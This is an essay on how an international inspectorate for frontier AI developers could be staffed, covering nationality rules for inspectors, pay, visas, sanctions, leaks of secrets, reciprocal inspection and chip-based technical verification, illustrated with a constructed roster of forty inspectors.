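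*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to describing inspectors' work inside a developer. Inspectors would review code, audit records of training runs, check that the company had carried out its promised tests and interview key staff. The paper notes that they would need specialised AI expertise, but it leaves the design of the agency that would employ them to later research.

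In 2023 Robert Trager and his co-authors proposed a body that would certify states instead of companies, which would avoid much of the staffing problem. Each government would regulate its own developers, and international auditors would check whether the rules were adequate and enforced. Belfield compares this body to the International Civil Aviation Organization. The proposed body's auditors would need to understand regulation better than they understood training runs, so it could recruit them almost anywhere.

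However, certification works badly when a national regulator is too close to its industry. Aviation authorities around the world relied on American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX until two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. China grounded it two days before the United States did. China would be very unlikely to accept an American regulator's assurances about an American AI model just because an auditor had approved the regulator's procedures.

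In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), Simon Chesterman and Wendy Hall, who both served on the UN's AI advisory body, call for a coalition of willing states to start an independent agency without waiting for the United States and China. Its tasks would include maintaining evidence, supporting common testing standards and helping governments build expertise. Such an agency could not enter a laboratory in San Francisco or Hangzhou, but it could hire and train people from other countries, whom an inspectorate would later need badly.

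### What Washington and Beijing have said

The United States and China are discussing AI, but they have not publicly discussed inspection. In September 2026 they agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing models before release. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. Bessent also said the two sides should "harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

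Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December but still disagreed over American restrictions on advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

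China has shown more interest in new international institutions than the Trump administration has. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which it wanted to base in Shanghai. But it proposed the organization as a forum for cooperation, and neither government appears to have publicly offered to let foreign inspectors into its AI developers.

The United States and China have therefore begun to make promises that the other cannot check. If the United States used the new channel to tell China that it had an escaped model under control, China could not verify this. But the two governments have not yet agreed to any limit on training or testing that inspectors could verify.

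### The argument for neutral staff

The case for impartial inspectors is that rival governments need a report both can believe, that neither would believe the other's officials, and that an employer answering to neither government can supply inspectors both would believe.

Governments need a shared report only if they have made commitments to each other. Suppose the United States and China both agreed not to begin a training run above a certain size without first testing their safeguards. Each would fear that the other was cheating. Wasil and colleagues point out that states may be much more willing to accept rules that they can verify. Without such an agreement, each government can use spies and satellites to follow the other's progress, and has little reason to open its own laboratories to inspectors.

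Governments that distrust each other's officials have good reason not to rely on each other's self-inspections, but less reason to hire neutral staff, because each could send its own officials to the other's sites and trust their reports. Neutral staff become useful when the host will not admit its rival's officials, or when other countries also want to know the result. Many countries would want to know, since a dangerous model could harm people far beyond the country that trained it.

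The most doubtful claim is that a neutral employer can supply credible inspectors. The best-qualified people mostly work for the developers, the developers' home states control who may enter, and any inspector could take secrets home.

### Where the expertise is

People learn to train frontier models where the computers are. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that the United States has about three quarters of the world's performance in large clusters of AI chips, and China about 15 per cent. Engineers from India, France or Canada can also have the right experience, but many gained it in California and may need an American visa or own shares in a company they would inspect.

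This shortage affects some tasks more than others. Inspectors who count chips and check serial numbers mainly need to know hardware, and there are many hardware engineers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. But inspectors need experience with large training runs to notice, for example, that a supposedly new model began with a lower error rate than an untrained model could have. That might mean the company built it from an earlier model that it never declared.

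An inspectorate would have to recruit inspectors on something like UN pay. In 2025 a UN specialist at grade P-4, which normally requires at least seven years' experience, earned a net base salary of roughly $90,000 to $110,000. With a cost-of-living supplement, the total was perhaps $150,000 to $200,000 in New York and less in The Hague or Vienna. Most UN staff pay no national income tax on their UN earnings.

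In the same year, Anthropic and OpenAI advertised many research jobs at about $300,000 to $550,000 before tax. A single person earning $450,000 in California would keep roughly $270,000. The difference in take-home salary could be about $100,000, which is large but not prohibitive. Shares make the difference much larger, and can be worth more than the salary at a company whose value is rising quickly. In 2025, Meta reportedly offered a few researchers packages of more than $100 million, which no public body could match.

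Some experts will work for less than AI companies pay. Britain's AI Security Institute pays far less than OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but it hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at both, as its chief scientist. An inspectorate with real access to every frontier developer might attract similar people. Recruiting a few committed experts would probably be easier than keeping dozens of them travelling for years.

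### A roster of forty inspectors

Even if the inspectorate recruits well, nationality rules could leave it unable to staff a visit. Suppose a visit to a developer needs eight inspectors who have worked on frontier training runs. The inspectorate has 14 Americans and 8 Chinese, all with that experience, and 18 people from other countries, only six of whom have it. If the rules excluded both Americans and Chinese from the visit, the inspectorate would be two qualified people short.

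The organisation might exclude nationals of the country it is visiting, because their government could put pressure on them. China's intelligence law, for instance, requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. The host might also refuse its rival's nationals as possible spies. That would leave only the six experienced people from third countries, so the team would be two short in either country.

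The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, already contains a similar double exclusion. An inspection team may not include nationals of either the inspected state or the state that requested the inspection.

| Rule | Experienced inspectors available in the United States | Experienced inspectors available in China |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude home and rival nationals | 6 | 6 |
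| Exclude home nationals only | 14 | 20 |
| Exclude rival nationals only | 20 | 14 |
| Exclude nobody | 28 | 28 |

The inspectorate has enough experts as long as it admits either nationals of the developer's own country or nationals of rival countries. Admitting rival nationals would be better, because if Americans inspected American companies without Chinese inspectors, the Chinese government would learn little more from the report than the US government could have told it directly.

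### Remedies for the shortage

A mixed team of two Americans, two Chinese and four others would meet the requirement in both countries. Each government would have its own nationals there to object if the others treated a company unfairly. The six experienced people from other countries could staff only one such team at a time. If each team instead had three Americans, two Chinese and three others, the inspectorate could carry out two visits at once. Each government would still have to let a few of its rival's nationals into its most important companies.

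The host government could refuse individual inspectors but not everyone from one country. The number of refusals should also be limited, or a government could reject a whole nationality one name at a time. If each state could refuse four inspectors and the inspectorate excluded home nationals, at least ten experienced people would remain for visits to the United States and 16 for visits to China. If a government learned that another inspector was a spy after using all four refusals, it could show the evidence in confidence to the head of the organisation, who could replace the inspector.

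The inspectorate could train some of its 12 inexperienced inspectors from other countries. It needs only two more experienced people from those countries to staff a visit, and perhaps four or five more to cover illness and holidays. A short course would not be enough, since trainees would have to spend months working on large training runs. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, which both signed the Paris Call, might take them, though both companies probably train smaller models than the leading American developers do. Training would be slow, but it would not require concessions from Washington or Beijing.

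A pay supplement of $100,000 a year for each of the 28 experienced inspectors would cost $2.8 million, about 3 per cent of the OPCW's annual budget. If untaxed, like most UN pay, it would bring their take-home income close to what a developer pays, excluding shares. The supplement should come from the organisation's regular budget and be the same for every nationality. Other staff might resent the difference, but the inspectorate could justify it more easily than it could justify missing an undeclared training run.

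Inspectors could agree to wait two years after leaving before working for any developer they had inspected. Paying their full salary during that time would add 20 per cent to the organisation's salary cost for a ten-year career. The treaty should also forbid developers from hiring them during that period, because an organisation has little control over people who have left. This rule would make reports more credible, but it would not increase the number of inspectors and might reduce that number.

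Mixed teams and a limit on refusals would solve the shortage at once if governments accepted them. Training and higher pay would take years, but a coalition like the one Chesterman and Hall propose could start on both now. Eight or more well-trained inspectors from other countries would also give a state less excuse to refuse a visit because the team included its rival's nationals.

### Visas, secrecy laws and sanctions

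A treaty that guaranteed visas for inspectors might not get them into the United States. A 1947 agreement requires the country to let foreign representatives reach UN headquarters, but in 2025 the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, before the General Assembly met. An inspectorate based in The Hague or Geneva would have even less influence over American visa decisions.

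An inspector with a visa could still face legal obstacles inside the building. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's own country, and the company may need a licence first. If parts of a developer's work were classified, inspectors without security clearance could not see them, so a government could limit an inspection by classifying more of the work. A treaty would have to exempt accepted inspectors from the export rules and provide another way to check the classified parts, perhaps through managed access.

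American sanctions on the International Criminal Court show what international officials may face if they displease a powerful state. In February 2025 President Trump authorised asset freezes and travel bans against people involved in the court's cases against Americans or nationals of American allies such as Israel. The court had issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister and had earlier opened an investigation that could cover American personnel in Afghanistan. By the end of 2025 the United States had sanctioned the chief prosecutor, his two deputies and eight judges.

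The sanctions affected officials who had never worked in the United States. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, told Le Monde in November 2025 that American companies had closed his accounts and that an online travel firm had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. Functional immunity protected him from lawsuits over his judgments but did not oblige a bank or a travel firm to serve him. The court had reportedly paid its staff three months' salary in advance to prepare for sanctions.

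An AI inspector would be in an even more awkward position, because US sanctions law generally forbids American companies to provide services to a listed person. A developer might have to stop helping an inspector as soon as the US government sanctioned her. China has similar powers. In March 2021 it sanctioned ten Europeans and four institutions, including a German institute that studies China, after the European Union sanctioned Chinese officials over Xinjiang.

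The comparison is imperfect because neither the United States nor Israel has joined the court, and the US government denies that the court has authority over their citizens. A government that had ratified an AI inspection treaty would have accepted the inspectors' authority, so it would find reprisals harder to justify. The treaty would still need a penalty for reprisals, which Article 100 lacks.

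An inspectorate could protect its staff better than the court could. It could pay them through banks that do little American business, guarantee their income if they are sanctioned, and arrange for another member state to give them residence. The treaty could also treat sanctions on an inspector as a refusal of inspection, which would let the other side suspend its own obligations. This would deter Washington or Beijing more than it would deter a state that wanted the treaty to fail.

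### Secrets an inspector could take away

Developers and their home states have good reason to fear leaks. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached even the third of RAND's five levels of security for model weights. The highest level should withstand attacks by the most capable states. Admitting foreign inspectors would add to the risk, because a foreign intelligence service might have recruited one of them.

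Inspectors can run tests on the developer's machines and leave with only the results, so they do not need their own copy of the weights. A training method is harder to protect, because an expert can remember it. However, companies already face much of this risk. Frontier developers employ hundreds or thousands of people who know their methods, and California does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Adding a few inspectors would not greatly increase the commercial danger.

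The danger to national security is different, because few employees who leave OpenAI go to work in Beijing. An inspectorate could divide the work so that American and Chinese inspectors checked hardware and interview records at each other's developers, while people from other countries read the code and training methods. But then the roster would again have only six people for the most difficult part of the visit, and those six would also become the most valuable targets for both countries' spies.

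### Inspection by rivals' own officials

The United States and Russia checked each other's nuclear weapons for years without neutral inspectors. Wasil and colleagues note that New START, a treaty that took effect in 2011 and limited the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each country to make 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. The inspectors counted warheads on missiles and bombers. Each government chose and paid its own experts and trusted what they reported.

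This would solve the shortage on the roster of 40. The eight Chinese inspectors would be just enough to visit an American developer, and eight of the 14 Americans could visit a Chinese one. Nobody would have to argue about whether the inspectors were impartial, because everyone would know whom they worked for.

New START inspectors, however, saw much less than AI inspectors would need to. Both countries already knew how to build warheads, and counting them revealed little about their design. A Chinese engineer who read an American developer's training code could learn how to improve a Chinese model. American officials would expect her to report what she learned to her government, since that would be her job.

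Either side can also easily end reciprocal inspections. American and Russian inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia formally barred American inspectors in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the following February. The treaty expired in February 2026. Having a neutral body employ the inspectors does not reliably prevent this, as the IAEA found in Iran, but a state that expels neutral inspectors has to answer to all the members of the treaty they work under instead of one rival.

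Other countries would also depend on what Washington and Beijing chose to tell them. The two governments might falsely accuse each other. They might also agree to ignore violations, for example if companies in both countries had broken a testing rule.

Brazil and Argentina combine inspection by rivals with inspection by outsiders. Both had run secret nuclear programmes, and in 1991 they created a joint agency, the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants. Most of the inspectors keep jobs in their national nuclear institutions and join inspections when the agency calls them. The IAEA also inspects both countries and reaches its own conclusions.

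Argentina and Brazil had already decided to end their nuclear rivalry, which made it much easier to accept inspections by both each other's officials and the IAEA. Even so, Brazil insisted in 2004 on hiding parts of its centrifuges from IAEA inspectors to protect its technology. The United States and China are still competing in AI, so they would probably hide more. But they could use the same combination of inspectors. Each country could send a few officials on visits to the other's developers, and neutral inspectors could write a separate report for all members of the oversight body. If the reports agreed, other governments could trust both more.

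### Technical verification

Machines could do some of the inspectors' work. Wasil and colleagues describe chips that would log their activity, report their location or send an alert when a user connected too many of them. Satellites could look for the heat of a hidden data centre, and its power use could give a rough idea of how much computing it did. Belfield describes checking a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the reply, which takes longer if someone has moved the chip far away.

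Gomes favours attestation, in which a chip produces evidence that outsiders can use to check what it is running. He combines it with an international body with a role similar to the IAEA's. Such checks could show that a large training run had taken place without exposing the data or the method, and they would apply equally to every company, whatever the inspectors' nationality.

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, considers this kind of control almost impossible. He told the Russian news site Lenta.ru in October 2026 that advanced work may be secret, that AI has many users and that people can build it into many other systems. This is a strong argument against trying to verify a complete ban, but it is less convincing for frontier training, which Belfield expects to involve only five to ten large companies and enormous data centres. Smaller models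 that anyone can download would remain outside the system.

Technical checks have gaps even at the frontier. Companies already own huge numbers of chips that lack the features these checks need, and would have to adapt or gradually replace them. Someone could alter a chip's software, falsify its location or spread a training run over several sites. Gomes cites an American case in which smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. An inspectorate that monitored only declared chips would miss smuggled ones.

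People would also have to trust whoever made the monitoring equipment. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and in July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether chips it sold in China contained hidden tracking features. Nvidia denied that they did. Beijing would be unlikely to accept monitoring equipment that only an American company understood. The two sides could design the equipment together, and inspectors could bring several identical devices, install one at random and let the host take the others apart.

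Chip logs could not show whether a company had ignored a warning from its safety team or left a bad test result out of a report. Wasil and colleagues recommend interviewing staff about such matters, and experienced people would still have to conduct the interviews. Technical verification would therefore reduce the number of experts needed on each visit, but would not replace them. In the constructed example, if reliable chip logs let the inspectorate send six people with frontier experience instead of eight, the six from countries other than the United States and China would be enough for a visit to either country, provided that neither government refused any of them and none of them fell ill.
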